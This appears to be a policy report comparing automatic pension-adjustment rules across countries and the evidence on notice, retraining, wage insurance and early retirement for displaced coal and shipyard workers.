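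The financial crisis of 2008 cut the value of the buffer fund and pushed the ratio below 1. Before the brake first took effect in 2010, Sweden changed the calculation to use a three-year average of the fund's value instead of its year-end value, which raised the ratio from about 0.97 to 0.98. Pensions still fell by about 3 per cent in 2010 and 4 per cent in 2011. Systems like Sweden's are meant to keep such costs out of the general budget, but the government also cut taxes on pensioners' income, which, as De Tavernier and Boulhol point out, passed part of the cost to that budget.

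Since 2017 the brake has spread each correction over three years. With a ratio of 0.98, the pension in the example would now rise to 10,070 kronor in the first year instead of falling. However, a real shortfall now takes longer to close.

The brake is unlikely to return soon. At the end of 2024 the ratio was 1.1695, and the buffer fund would have had to lose about 89 per cent of its value to trigger it, according to European Pensions' *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system*. Pensionsmyndigheten's *Orange rapport 2025* reports that the parties' pension group agreed in August 2025 to add a "gas" pedal, which raises pensions when the system has a lasting surplus. It can first apply in 2027, according to the pensions magazine IPE. Sharing the gains may make the brake easier to defend, but it will leave less money in the fund for the next crisis.

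### Canada's default provision

Canada's pension law, the *Canada Pension Plan* (Government of Canada, 2018), lets finance ministers choose how to deal with a shortfall but sets a default in case they don't. Every three years the chief actuary calculates the lowest contribution rate that would sustain the plan over the long term. If that rate is higher than the legal one, the federal and provincial ministers can raise contributions or publish a recommendation not to. If they do neither, contributions rise by half the gap and pensions get no inflation increases for three years.

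For larger gaps, the contribution increase comes in three steps. Suppose the legal rate is 9.5 per cent and the actuary calculates that the plan needs 10.1 per cent. With inflation of 2 per cent a year, the default would have these effects:

| | Combined contribution rate | Frozen pension | Pension with normal indexation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.5% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Year 1 | 9.6% | $1,000 | $1,020 |
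| Year 2 | 9.7% | $1,000 | $1,040 |
| Year 3 | 9.8% | $1,000 | $1,061 |

By the third year the pension would buy about 6 per cent less than before. Nothing in the provision restores the missed increases afterwards.

The latest full actuarial review, OSFI's *Actuarial Report (32nd) on the Canada Pension Plan* (2025), confirms that the default would raise contributions in stages and could temporarily freeze pensions. The provision has never taken effect. The contribution rate for the original plan has stayed at 9.9 per cent since 2003, which is more than the plan has needed. The required rate was 9.84 per cent in the Government of Canada's *24th Actuarial Report Supplementing the Actuarial Report on the Canada Pension Plan*, which used figures from the end of 2006, and 9.21 per cent for 2028 to 2033 in the 2025 review, partly because investments had done better than expected. The default may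 have encouraged ministers to keep the plan sound, but it has not faced a test like Sweden's.

Canada is now reducing its safety margin. The Government of Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026 Implementation Act* (2026) cuts the rate to 9.5 per cent from 2027, once the government brings that part of the law into force. The required rate would then be 9.22 per cent, according to OSFI's *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report* (2026), so the margin would shrink from 0.69 to 0.28 percentage points. In *Is $133 per year worth new risks to your retirement security?*, the public-sector union CUPE warns that the cut makes a pension freeze more likely, and that governments will find it much harder to agree to raise the rate again than to cut it.

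The same act would shift part of the cost of a small shortfall from contributors to pensioners, though the actuary's report describes these amendments as technical. Under the old wording, if the legal rate were 9.5 per cent and the plan needed 9.7, the default would have raised the contribution rate by the full gap without freezing pensions. The new wording would raise the rate by half the gap and freeze pensions.

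### Germany's formula and its 48 per cent floor

German workers earn one pension point for each year at the average wage, and more or fewer if they earn more or less. A monthly pension is the number of points multiplied by the value of a point. Each July the value changes with wages and the contribution rate, and, since 2005, with a sustainability factor:

sustainability factor = 1 − 0.25 × growth in the number of pensioners per contributor.

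If wages rise by 3 per cent, the number of pensioners per contributor rises by 2 per cent and the contribution rate stays the same, pensions are multiplied by 1.03 × 0.995, a rise of about 2.5 per cent. Losing half a percentage point a year would leave pensions almost 10 per cent lower relative to wages after 20 years. If the change in the ratio had a weight of 1 instead of 0.25, pensioners would bear its whole cost. Politicians chose 0.25 as a compromise to keep the contribution rate below 22 per cent and the standard pension above 43 per cent of wages until 2030.

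The formula can't reduce pensions in cash terms. This protection blocked cuts in 2005, 2006 and 2010, and the government recovered the money through smaller increases until 2013. A law passed in 2018 suspended that catch-up. It also required that, until 2025, contributions stay at or below 20 per cent and the net pension of someone who had earned the average wage for 45 years stay at or above 48 per cent of average net pay.

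On 5 December 2025 the Bundestag voted to keep the floor until 2031. Without it, the standard pension would have fallen to about 47 per cent of wages by then, according to the German Federal Government's *Absolute majority in favour of the 2025 pension package* (2025). For someone on 1,500 euros a month, the difference is about 31 euros. PwC's *Bundesrat stimmt Rentenpaket 2025 zu* reports that the upper house approved the law two weeks later, so the floor still applied in 2026. The floor will override the formula for much of the decade from 2025 to 2035, when De Tavernier and Boulhol expected ageing to have its largest effect.

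The floor passes much of the cost to taxpayers. *Kurzexpertise Rentenpaket 2025* (2025), a critical analysis, estimates that the package would raise the share of federal tax revenue going to the pension system from about a quarter to more than 30 per cent. Domingues, Dullien and colleagues (2025) reply that federal funding would stay below its 2003 peak as a share of GDP. Both claims can be true, and Germany can probably afford the floor for now. But the sustainability factor was meant to split the cost of ageing between pensioners and contributors, and the floor spares pensioners most of their share just as that cost rises.

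### Why Japan's rule waited for inflation

In 2004 Japan adopted a rule that makes pensions grow more slowly than prices. It lowers each year's increase by the percentage fall in the number of contributors, averaged over three years, plus a fixed 0.3 points to account for rising life expectancy. If the number of contributors falls by an average of 0.6 per cent, the increase is 0.9 points lower.

The rule cannot itself make pensions fall in cash terms, so it needs inflation to work. With a planned reduction of 0.9 points, its effect would be:

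| Inflation | Change in pensions | Reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +1.1% | 0.9 points |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5 points |
| −0.5% | −0.5% | None |

Prices in Japan rose slowly or fell for most of the following decade. In 2013 and 2014 the government was still reducing pensions to make up for earlier falls in prices, and it first applied the 2004 rule in 2015. Ten missed reductions of 0.9 points each would leave pensions more than 9 per cent higher than planned.

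In 2018 Japan began carrying missed reductions forward to later years. This makes the rule more effective over time, but pensioners may face a larger reduction when high inflation is already hurting them. The government can also suspend the rule if a review, held every five years, projects that the standard pension will fall below 50 per cent of wages before the next review.

### How often governments suspend the rules

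De Tavernier and Boulhol found that 24 of the 38 OECD countries had at least one automatic rule in 2021, not counting ordinary indexation to prices or wages. Several other rules had already failed or changed:

| Country | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A 1997 law reduced pensions as life expectancy rose | A new government withdrew it a year later |
| Italy | Starting pensions changed with life expectancy every ten years | The government postponed the first change from 2005 to 2010 |
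| Slovakia | The pension age rose year for year with life expectancy from 2017 | The government abolished the link from 2020 |
| Spain | A 2013 law tied pension increases to the system's finances | Parliament went back to price indexation in 2018 |
| Netherlands | The pension age was to rise year for year with life expectancy from 2025 | A 2019 agreement reduced the link to two-thirds |
| Netherlands | Underfunded workplace schemes had to cut pensions | The government partly suspended the rule |

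At least six of the 26 countries that had adopted a rule had dropped, suspended or weakened one, if Sweden's softened brake counts. That share, nearly a quarter, probably understates how fragile the rules are. Many of the other 20 countries rely on individual savings accounts, where a pension depends on how much money is in the account. Others have rules that have never been triggered, such as Finland's, which raises contributions if the reserve fund gets too small.

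Spain's rule failed after raising pensions by only its minimum of 0.25 per cent a year for four years. With inflation at 2 per cent, an increase that small would cut a pension's buying power by 1.7 per cent a year, and most pensioners cannot make up the loss by working more. Pensioners protested, and a new government came to power in 2018. The protests also led Spain to suspend, and later abolish, a separate rule that would have reduced new pensions as life expectancy rose.

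Governments also override formulas that would cost too much. Britain suspended its triple lock for a year in 2022 because a rebound in wages after the pandemic would have raised pensions by about 8 per cent.

Fixed timetables aren't necessarily safer. In 2011 the Czech Republic decided that its pension age would keep rising by two months a year after reaching 65 in 2030. In 2016 it capped the age at 65, and it has since decided to raise it to 67.

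### What the lasting rules have in common

Small adjustments help these rules last. Finland reduces new pensions a little each year as people live longer, using average death rates over five years so that one winter with unusually many deaths has little effect. By 2021 the rule had cut new pensions by 4.3 per cent compared with 2009, or less than 0.4 points a year. Italy waited ten years, and the first correction was so large that the government backed away from it. Governments can also announce small changes well in advance. Dutch workers learn of an increase in the pension age five years ahead, and Danish workers 15 years ahead.

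The rules that last also tend to spread losses between workers and pensioners. Sweden's brake affects both groups, while Spain's index put the burden on people who had already retired. Political support matters too, and five Swedish parties had written their system together, whereas Spain adopted its index without broad agreement. Whether a rule lasts may therefore depend as much on the country as on the rule's design, since parties that can agree on a reform are probably also more willing to keep it.

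A default provision works best if both sides dislike it and believe it will happen. Under Canada's default, workers and employers would pay more and pensioners would lose their inflation increases, so neither side gains much by refusing to negotiate. The automatic benefit cut that Americans face in 2032 is also a default, but it falls entirely on beneficiaries and is so large and sudden that politicians can expect Congress to prevent it. Canada's default responds to a forecast shortfall, when a small correction may still be enough. However, ministers can still agree to do nothing if they publish that decision.

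An automatic rule is a poor way to repair a system that is already short of money. De Tavernier and Boulhol recommend closing the existing gap through ordinary legislation first and using the rule for changes that nobody can predict. Canada did this by scheduling its increase to 9.9 per cent before relying on the default. A government that starts with a large deficit has to make the rule harsh, which gives its successors a reason to suspend it.

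### Whether formulas avoid accountability

Critics say that automatic rules take pensions out of democratic politics. A minister can blame an unpopular cut on a formula that a previous parliament adopted, and voters may not know whom to hold responsible. De Tavernier and Boulhol reply that parliament debates the formula before adopting it and can change it at any time. They add that keeping the pension age fixed is also a choice, because it moves money from future workers to pensioners as people live longer.

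Pension rules that adjust automatically still depend on the technical choices inside their formulas. Japan's fixed allowance of 0.3 percentage points for longer lives turned out to be too small, especially for men. Canada's default adjustment depends on the chief actuary's assumptions. The chief actuary whom the government dismissed in 1998 reportedly claimed to have been pressured to change them, after early calculations showed that the legal contribution rate was slightly too low. The chief actuary's office now commissions an outside review of each report, which makes such pressure easier to detect.

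A formula based on averages can also treat people unequally. Low earners tend to die earlier, and the OECD has estimated that a typical three-year gap in life expectancy reduces their total pension by 13 per cent compared with high earners' pensions. Linking the pension age to average life expectancy does not widen this gap if everyone gains years at a similar rate. But if the gains go mainly to the well-off, low earners have to work longer because other people are living longer. The gap widened in Finland and the United States and narrowed in Italy and Estonia, so a link that is fair in one country may be unfair in another.

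Denmark keeps elected politicians responsible by requiring parliament to approve each increase in the pension age. The proposed age comes from the formula, and members have to vote for or against it in public. They vote every five years, and each change takes effect 15 years later, so workers still get long notice. But every vote gives parliament another chance to delay the increase.

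## Supporting workers who lose their jobs

When a mine or shipyard closes, a few thousand workers and their families bear most of the loss, much of it in the first year, whereas a pension rule can spread a loss over millions of people and several decades. Governments have tried to reduce workers' losses with intensive job placement, longer notice of dismissal, retraining, wage insurance and early retirement. The evidence that these measures work is much stronger for some than for others.

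### How much displaced miners lost

*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) follows 2,152 British miners who were aged 25 to 55 when they left the industry for good between 1979 and 1995. Almost the whole industry disappeared, so there was no comparison group of miners who had kept their jobs. The paper instead matches the departing miners with manufacturing manual workers of similar age, hours and earnings in similar places. The table shows how far the miners' earnings fell relative to those of the matched workers.

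| Measure | After one year | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of miners in work | −40% | −20% |
| Earnings of miners who returned to work within four years | −80% | −10 to −20% |
| Earnings of all miners, counting those without recorded pay as zero | −90% | −30% |

The miners lost the equivalent of four to six years' pay over the 15 years, with later losses discounted at 5 per cent a year. The higher figure is about £100,000 at 2000 prices. A well-known American estimate for workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs is a loss of 1.7 years' pay over 20 years.

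The higher figure probably overstates the fall in miners' living standards. The pay records leave out the self-employed, and a man living on a pension or redundancy money counts as having earned nothing. On the other hand, British manufacturing was also shedding jobs in the 1980s, so comparing miners with the matched workers may understate the miners' losses.

Even on the higher estimate, lower pay accounted for about two-thirds of the loss, so miners still earned less after finding new jobs. Some of the pay gap may reflect extra pay for dangerous work, which a miner would not need in a warehouse. Rud and colleagues could not separate this effect from the effects of losing specialised skills or a strong union.

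*The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* (Haywood, Janser and Koch, 2021) uses a model based on employment records to estimate what German lignite miners lose when their jobs end. The average lifetime loss is about 155,000 euros, or 5.8 years' earnings. Lower pay and less secure jobs account for more than 97 per cent of the loss, and unemployment for almost none. Workers aged 31 to 49 lose the most, about 337,000 euros each, because they have reached a high wage and would have gone on earning it for many years.

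Pit closures also harmed miners' children. *The Death of King Coal and the Scars of Deindustrialization* (Brey and Rueda, 2024) studied British people born in 1958 and 1970. Those exposed to pit closures in childhood had worse health throughout their lives and built up less wealth, and some of the damage to health passed to the next generation. Few moved away, and moving only partly reduced the harm. Jobs were plentiful during the closures of the 1960s, when those born in 1958 were children, so the availability of other work may not have been enough to protect families.

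### Intensive support in Sweden

When the shipyard at Uddevalla closed and the iron ore mines in northern Sweden cut jobs, the government gave the displaced workers much more help than usual. *Long‐term effects of public policy for displaced workers in Sweden* (Ohlsson and Storrie, 2012) compares these workers, followed until 1999, with a large sample of people who lost their jobs in other closures in 1987 and 1988 and received only the ordinary support. The shipyard workers and miners had higher employment and earnings than the comparison group, and their unemployment was no higher.

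This is encouraging, because the difference lasted well over a decade. But the comparison can't show which part of the help worked, and the two groups also lost their jobs at different times. The miners lost theirs in 1983 and the shipyard workers from 1985, two to five years before the comparison group. In the early 1990s Sweden suffered its worst labour market shock since the 1930s (Forslund and Krueger 2008, *Did Active Labour Market Policies Help Sweden Rebound from the Depression*). Swedish employers generally have to lay off their newest staff first, so a shipyard worker who had found a job in 1986 would have been safer in that crisis than someone who had started in 1989, even if the extra help had done nothing.

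Other differences between the groups may have had the opposite effect. The comparison group lost their jobs during a boom, when new jobs were easier to find. Uddevalla also had the short-lived Volvo plant.

The evidence is firmer for one part of intensive support, a good adviser. *Displaced workers* (Fredriksson 2018) reports on a Swedish setting where jobseekers were assigned to advisers by chance. An adviser one standard deviation better than average raised the probability of leaving unemployment within 90 days by 11 per cent. Advisers who met their clients frequently tended to get better results, and a government can copy frequent meetings more easily than talent.

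Sweden came first in a comparison of OECD countries cited by Tillväxtanalys (2021), a government agency for policy analysis, with 89 per cent of redundant workers back in work within a year. Fredriksson found that the average laid-off worker there caught up with others' earnings after seven years, whereas the British miners were still far behind after 15. However, only 7 per cent of the laid-off Swedes had been in a mass layoff, so the difference is partly due to comparing ordinary redundancies with the end of an industry. A programme that works in Sweden may help less where fewer employers are hiring.

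### Longer notice of dismissal

In labour law, notice is the warning an employer gives an individual worker, and all OECD countries require some. Many Swedish agreements for white-collar staff give workers with ten years' service an extra six months of notice if they are 55 or older when they receive it. Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (*Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, 2024) used this rule to compare workers just above and just below that age.

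Workers just over 55 received 2.6 months more notice than those just under, who got about 6.7 months. They stayed in their old jobs 1.3 months longer but started new ones at about the same time as the younger group, so they spent about 1.3 months less out of work. Their new jobs paid 6.1 per cent less than their old ones, against 9.3 per cent less for the younger group. Altogether, the older group gained 1.6 months' pay. The difference in annual earnings had disappeared by the second year after notification, so longer notice reduced the workers' losses but did not change their long-term prospects.

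Some employers paid extra severance instead of giving the full notice, which allowed the researchers to compare the two:

- An extra month's notice reduced time out of work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7 per cent.
- Extra severance of about a month's pay lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and did not raise later pay.

This is probably because people search more effectively while they still have a job. In three tests, Cederlöf and colleagues found that the same amount of searching was at least 12 per cent more likely to lead to a job if the person was still employed. This counts against relying mainly on lump sums, as Britain did in the 1980s, though a miner with debts from the strike may have needed the cash more than time to search.

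Workers also responded much more strongly to learning when their own jobs would end than to general news of layoffs. About 10 per cent were looking for other work before any such news. The share rose when the employer reported planned cuts, and reached about 30 per cent when individuals learned they would lose their jobs. Announcing that an industry will shrink may therefore do little for workers until they know when their own jobs will end.

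Longer notice costs employers money. Workers under notice produced roughly a third less, and firms kept some people longer than was efficient. The benefits still exceeded the costs by an estimated 0.3 months' pay per worker, but the cost estimate relies on stronger assumptions than the benefit estimate. The results come from white-collar staff aged 52 to 58 whose employers had not gone bankrupt, so they cannot show what several years' notice would achieve in a town where thousands of people are looking for work at once.

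### Retraining

From 1962 to 2022, the United States ran a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Trainees had different skills and prospects from other displaced workers, so simply comparing the two groups' outcomes would be misleading.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by using differences between the officials who decided whether a group of workers qualified. Some approved more applications than others, and chance largely determined which official handled a case, so two similar groups from the same industry could get different decisions. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers.

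Workers who retrained mostly took short vocational courses and gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. But their yearly earnings advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade, perhaps because their skills had gone out of date.

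The programme cost about $50,000 per person over two years, with training at about $10,000 a year and extended benefits at another $15,000. Hyman estimated the annual rate of return at between zero and 9.1 per cent, but thought the true figure was probably higher because some of the workers approved for training never took it. Schochet and colleagues had found little effect in 2012, but they followed workers for only four years, and many of their trainees finished during a severe recession.

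Retraining changed people's careers most in places with high unemployment, where workers approved for it were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

More recent evidence covers office jobs as well as factory work. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues analysed 1.9 million courses that a federal programme funded between 2012 and 2024. Training raised the earnings of people from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, compared with similar jobseekers who received only help with their search. They earned more mainly because they moved into less exposed work. The true effect could be smaller, because people who sign up for a course may be more determined than others. It could also shrink if many more people retrained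 at once.

### Wage insurance

From 2009 the American trade programme also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over, without requiring them to train. It paid up to half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Workers qualified only if their new job paid $50,000 or less. The Dutch mines had used the same idea, covering 60 per cent of the gap.

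A worker who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 received half the difference, or $5,000 a year. If the new job paid only $30,000, the worker would receive $10,000 in the first year and reach the limit, so the insurance would replace a quarter of the pay lost over two years. A British miner whose pay fell by the same 40 per cent would have been in this position, with most of the 15-year loss still to come.

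*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit of 50, using data on 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms. American disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which reduces employment. To correct for this, the study subtracted the change in employment at 50 among workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed.

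Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than workers just too young to qualify. The effect disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. That was a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 that the younger workers had earned on average.

Wage insurance speeds up the return to work because it makes low-paid offers more attractive, which also gives people more reason to search. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that it led workers to settle for bad jobs. Eligible workers' new jobs paid no less, probably because long unemployment tends to lower the wages people are offered. However, these workers were no more likely to change industry or move house, so wage insurance did not have the effect that retraining had in depressed areas.

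The programme appears to have paid for itself, since the extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the payments. But fewer than 0.3 per cent of new unemployment benefit claimants were eligible, and employers did not know who they were. A national scheme might lead some firms to offer lower wages, and subsidised workers might take jobs that others would have got, as former miners did in Limburg. The study also measured the effect only around the age of 50, so a 35-year-old might respond differently.

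The eligibility rules for wage insurance matter as much as the size of the payment. A Canadian trial covered 75 per cent of the gap between old and new wages, but only for people who found full-time work within 26 weeks, and it had modest effects. Among Americans eligible for wage insurance who found work, more than 40 per cent took longer than 26 weeks. A German scheme required people to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

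Wage insurance may also achieve as much as retraining for far less money. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found signs in data from Virginia that the two had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. The average recipient of the American insurance got about $5,600, roughly a ninth of the cost of two years' training with benefits.

The study that estimated German lignite miners' losses also proposed a more generous version, in which the state would cover the whole pay gap for five years for anyone who moved to a lower-paid job outside coal. *Coal phase-out could be cheaper than currently implemented in Germany* (2024), a press release from MCC, the climate institute behind the study, puts the cost at about 0.6 billion euros for some 10,000 workers, who would be left with almost no overall loss. Without help, they would lose 2.2 billion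 euros if coal ended in 2030 and 1.5 billion if it ended in 2038.

These figures come from a simulation and may be too optimistic. A payment of 0.6 billion euros cannot by itself make up for a loss of 1.5 billion or more. The rest presumably has to come from people spending more time employed. The American results suggest they would, but nobody has tested the scheme with German miners. Covering the full gap also gives a worker no financial reason to prefer a job at 45,000 euros to an easier one at 35,000 while the payments last.

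### Early-retirement bridges

Germany chose early retirement instead. It has set aside about 5 billion euros so that coal workers can stop working at 58 without a reduction in their pensions. About 1.6 billion of this is for lignite mining, the part comparable with the 0.6 billion for wage insurance.

Bridges to retirement are popular with unions and governments because they remove most of the uncertainty that makes workers resist a closure. A miner can tell from his date of birth whether he will qualify, whereas retraining helps him only if an employer hires him afterwards. Older workers have often spent decades in the union and would find it hardest to start again. Their departure also frees jobs for younger colleagues, as it did in the Ruhr, so both groups have a reason to accept the plan.

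Bridge payments for older workers do little for those who lose most. A 45-year-old German miner is too young to receive them and faces a much larger lifetime loss than a 58-year-old colleague. The payments also discourage people from working in places that need them. Lusatia, one of Germany's two main lignite regions, is short of skilled workers, according to MCC.

How much work a bridge wastes depends on what the person would otherwise have done:

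lost work = years on the bridge × chance of having worked without it.

A seven-year bridge to retirement means an expected loss of 5.6 years of work if the person would otherwise have had an 80 per cent chance of a job, but only 1.4 years if the chance was 20 per cent. In the British coalfields the chance was often low. By 1991 about half of the men who had been miners in 1981 described themselves as permanently sick or as having retired early, according to research that Rud and colleagues cite. A formal bridge would have given them a more secure income without taking many people out of work.

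### Matching the help to the worker

Age is the easiest criterion to write into a law, but the evidence suggests that local demand for labour and the worker's skills matter at least as much. The table lists a suggested first choice of support for each situation, in addition to early notice and a good adviser.

| Worker | Employers nearby are hiring | Few jobs nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that other industries use | Wage insurance | Help with moving, then wage insurance |
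| Specialised skills, many years to retirement | A short course for a known vacancy, then wage insurance | Longer retraining and help with moving |
| Specialised skills, close to retirement | Wage insurance until the pension starts | Early-retirement bridge |

The evidence for the right-hand column is weaker. Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance worked about equally well in areas of high and low unemployment. But even an American county with high unemployment usually has more employers than a town that has just lost its only mine, and wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job.

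A hypothetical 38-year-old mine electrician earns 50,000 euros a year and lives near a city where builders and factories need electricians. She could move at once to a job paying 42,000. A two-year course might later get her 46,000, but she would give up 84,000 euros in wages to take it. At an extra 4,000 a year, she would need 21 years to recover that money, ignoring any allowance she received while studying. Wage insurance covering half the gap between her old and new pay for two years would cost the state 8,000 euros and bring her income to 46,000 straight away. The German proposal would cost 40,000 and keep her at her old pay for five years. With several months' notice, she might find a better offer before either payment was necessary.

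Her colleague is a 57-year-old face worker in an isolated town, with no qualifications outside mining and eight years until his pension. A two-year course would leave him only six years to use what he had learned, and there may be no employer who needs it. If his chance of finding work is 20 per cent, a bridging payment of 30,000 euros a year until his pension would cost 240,000 euros and lose an expected 1.6 years of work. That is expensive, but he would probably need some benefit anyway.

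Suppose a warehouse then opens nearby and offers him a job at 32,000 euros a year. Topping up his pay to his old wage of 50,000 until he retires would cost 144,000 euros, 96,000 less than the bridge. He would also be better off and paying tax. But if the rules stopped his bridge as soon as he earned a wage, without replacing it, he would gain only 2,000 euros a year by taking the job and would probably stay at home.

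## Which institutional features went with timely preparation

Some governments gave workers years of notice and others only weeks. Six institutional features might explain the difference: a requirement that someone respond to the forecast, a body with the power to decide, representation for the people likely to lose out, a dated timetable with a default provision, money set aside in advance, and work or income arranged before the announcement.

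Notice is the fairest outcome to test them against, because money and somewhere to go are already part of the definition of preparation.

In the table, "partly" in the forecast column means an official body reported on the problem but no law required a reply. Losers count as having a seat if they or their representatives helped negotiate the terms. Sweden's pension brake counts as a default because it works without a vote. A dash means the feature does not apply.

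| Case | Forecast someone must answer | Power to decide | Seat for losers | Timetable with default | Money in advance | Work or income first | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch coal, 1965 | No | Yes | Yes | Dates only | Partly | Yes | 9 years |
| German hard coal, 2007 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Dates only | Yes | Yes | 11 years |
| British coal, 1984 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Weeks |
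| Japanese ships, 1978 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Dates only | Partly | Partly | Under 2 years |
| Swedish ships, 1977 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Little |
| British ships, 1977 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Little |
| Canadian pensions, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | 18 years |
| Swedish pensions, 1998 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – | 5 to 21 years |
| American pensions, 1983 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | – | 17 years for the pension age |
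| British pensions, 2007 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Dates only | No | – | 17 years for the pension age |
| American pensions, now | Partly | No | – | Default only | Yes | – | No decision yet |

### The evidence for each feature

Canada provides the best evidence linking a duty to respond to forecasts with timely preparation, especially when compared with the United States. Canada's finance ministers were legally required to review contribution rates, and most of them agreed on an increase after using only a tenth of their 20-year lead time. Congress had no such duty, and if its lead time runs from 1995 to 2032, it has used 31 of 37 years, or 84 per cent, without deciding. However, Canada also started with a lower contribution rate and more immediate budget pressures, which may explain part of the difference. The Dutch coal case is evidence against the importance of such a duty, because the government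 acted without one.

The American stalemate is also the best evidence that somebody needs the power to decide. British coal shows that this power is not enough, because a government with a large majority and ownership of the mines still gave the men at Cortonwood only weeks' notice of closure. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) reviews firmer evidence from climate policy. In a study of 169 countries, setting up a climate ministry cut emissions by a cumulative 1.06 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person after five years, but only in countries with capable administrations. In Germany, economic ministries could override climate goals because they controlled the budgets.

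The strongest case for including the groups that stand to lose in negotiations comes from Limburg, where unions used something close to a veto to obtain replacement work instead of keeping the pits open. In Sweden's shipyards, by contrast, protests postponed closures that the state company had already announced. Sweden later reformed its pensions without including unions in the negotiations. What the losing groups can bargain over seems to matter more than whether they take part. Caldecott and colleagues found that powerful unions won higher immediate compensation, but that workers and regions did not necessarily end up better off.

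German hard coal is the best example of the value of set dates, since a miner could work out in 2007 whether he would qualify for the bridge before the last pit closed. The British pension age is evidence against relying on such dates, because a new government brought forward the increase for women within a few years. Dates and long notice also go together partly by definition, as nobody can have 11 years' notice of an unknown date. The evidence for a default provision is thinner. Canada's has never taken effect, and the benefit cut due in 2032 has not yet led Congress to act.

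The best example of setting money aside is the RAG Foundation, which uses assets that do not depend on a working pit to pay for pumping water out of the Ruhr's mines. Without such funds, the public often pays. *How can socio-economic transitions be better managed?* (Atteridge and Strambo, 2021) examines the decline of steel in Britain and in Newcastle, Australia, of Kodak in Rochester, New York, and of gold mining in South Africa's Free State. In all but the British case, taxpayers took on some of the industry's clean-up costs. The American pension reserves are a counter-example to setting money aside, because they have hidden the shortfall from voters and made it easier to put off a decision.

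Dutch coal is again the best example of arranging work or income before the announcement. Help can come without notice of closure, as at the Swedish shipyard Kockums, where workers had retraining and early retirement from the early 1980s but no closing date until 1986. Arranging help may also win votes. According to Campos and colleagues, Spain's agreement to support coal areas raised the governing party's vote share by 1.8 percentage points in municipalities affected by closures, compared with similar ones elsewhere.

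The OECD's *Learning from past and ongoing transitions* (2023) advises announcing a closure only when there is a clear timeline and a programme of assistance. But workers get less notice if they have to wait for officials to put the programme together. If the losses are only a few years away, a government may do better to announce the date first, since many workers look for another job only once they know their own will end.

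### Other explanations for early action

A tight labour market explains where displaced workers went better than it explains when governments made their decisions. Employers were hiring in Britain in the 1960s, as they were in Limburg, but Britain made no plan for the end of mining. Germany gave its last miners 11 years' notice, even though work in their region had been scarce for decades.

Gas income made the Dutch programme easier to afford. Caldecott and colleagues put national subsidies for coal prices and for rebuilding Limburg's economy at about 11.6 billion euros in 2017 prices, or some 258,000 euros for each of the 45,000 mining jobs. They also cite an estimate that each lasting new job cost 300,000 to 400,000 euros. Few governments could spend that much per job on a larger industry. However, Britain had North Sea gas and did not prepare, and Germany paid for a long notice period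 without a comparable windfall. Gas may have helped the Dutch as much by making the forecast believable as by providing income.

State ownership is a weaker explanation. Molkenboer plausibly argued that it made government involvement in the Dutch closures unavoidable. But governments also owned Britain's pits and most of the Swedish and British shipyards, and their workers got little notice.

Size is harder to rule out. The two coal industries with long notice had 35,000 and 45,000 workers left, while Britain's had 237,000 in 1980. Paying every older miner until his pension is much easier in a small industry. But Sweden's shipyards employed only about 25,000 people, and the government still spent a decade rescuing them. A small industry can also be more geographically concentrated. Molkenboer thought closing the Dutch mines quickly in such a limited area made new jobs unusually hard to find.

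The most serious rival explanation is that ageing is slow and predictable, which makes long notice possible. Every default provision in the table belongs to a pension system, so the apparent benefit of defaults could come from the nature of the problem instead. But slowness alone does not produce early action, as the American case shows. Atteridge and Strambo found the same in industry. Three of their four declines lasted a decade or more, and no local or national government used the time to prepare for closure or mass job losses. Governments in Britain and Australia tried to revive the steel industry instead.

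### Elections and interest-group bargaining

Political scientists have paid more attention to two broader institutions: how a country elects its parliament and how its government bargains with organised interests. Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, compared climate policy in 18 rich democracies from 1995 to 2009. Like preparation for a structural shock, climate policy imposes costs now for a later benefit. Finnegan measured those costs by how far government policy raised the price of carbon-based energy above the world market price. The increase averaged 655 dollars per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark and 13 in France, while policy in the United States, Canada and Australia amounted to a subsidy.

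Policy was more demanding in countries where parties' seats closely matched their votes, and in those where national employers' and union federations routinely took part in policymaking. Finnegan's explanation has two steps:

1. Under proportional voting, a government that loses a few votes loses few seats and may stay in a coalition, so it can risk raising consumers' prices.
2. A federation can commit its members to a deal, so the government can offer industry compensation and expect support, or at least no public campaign, in return.

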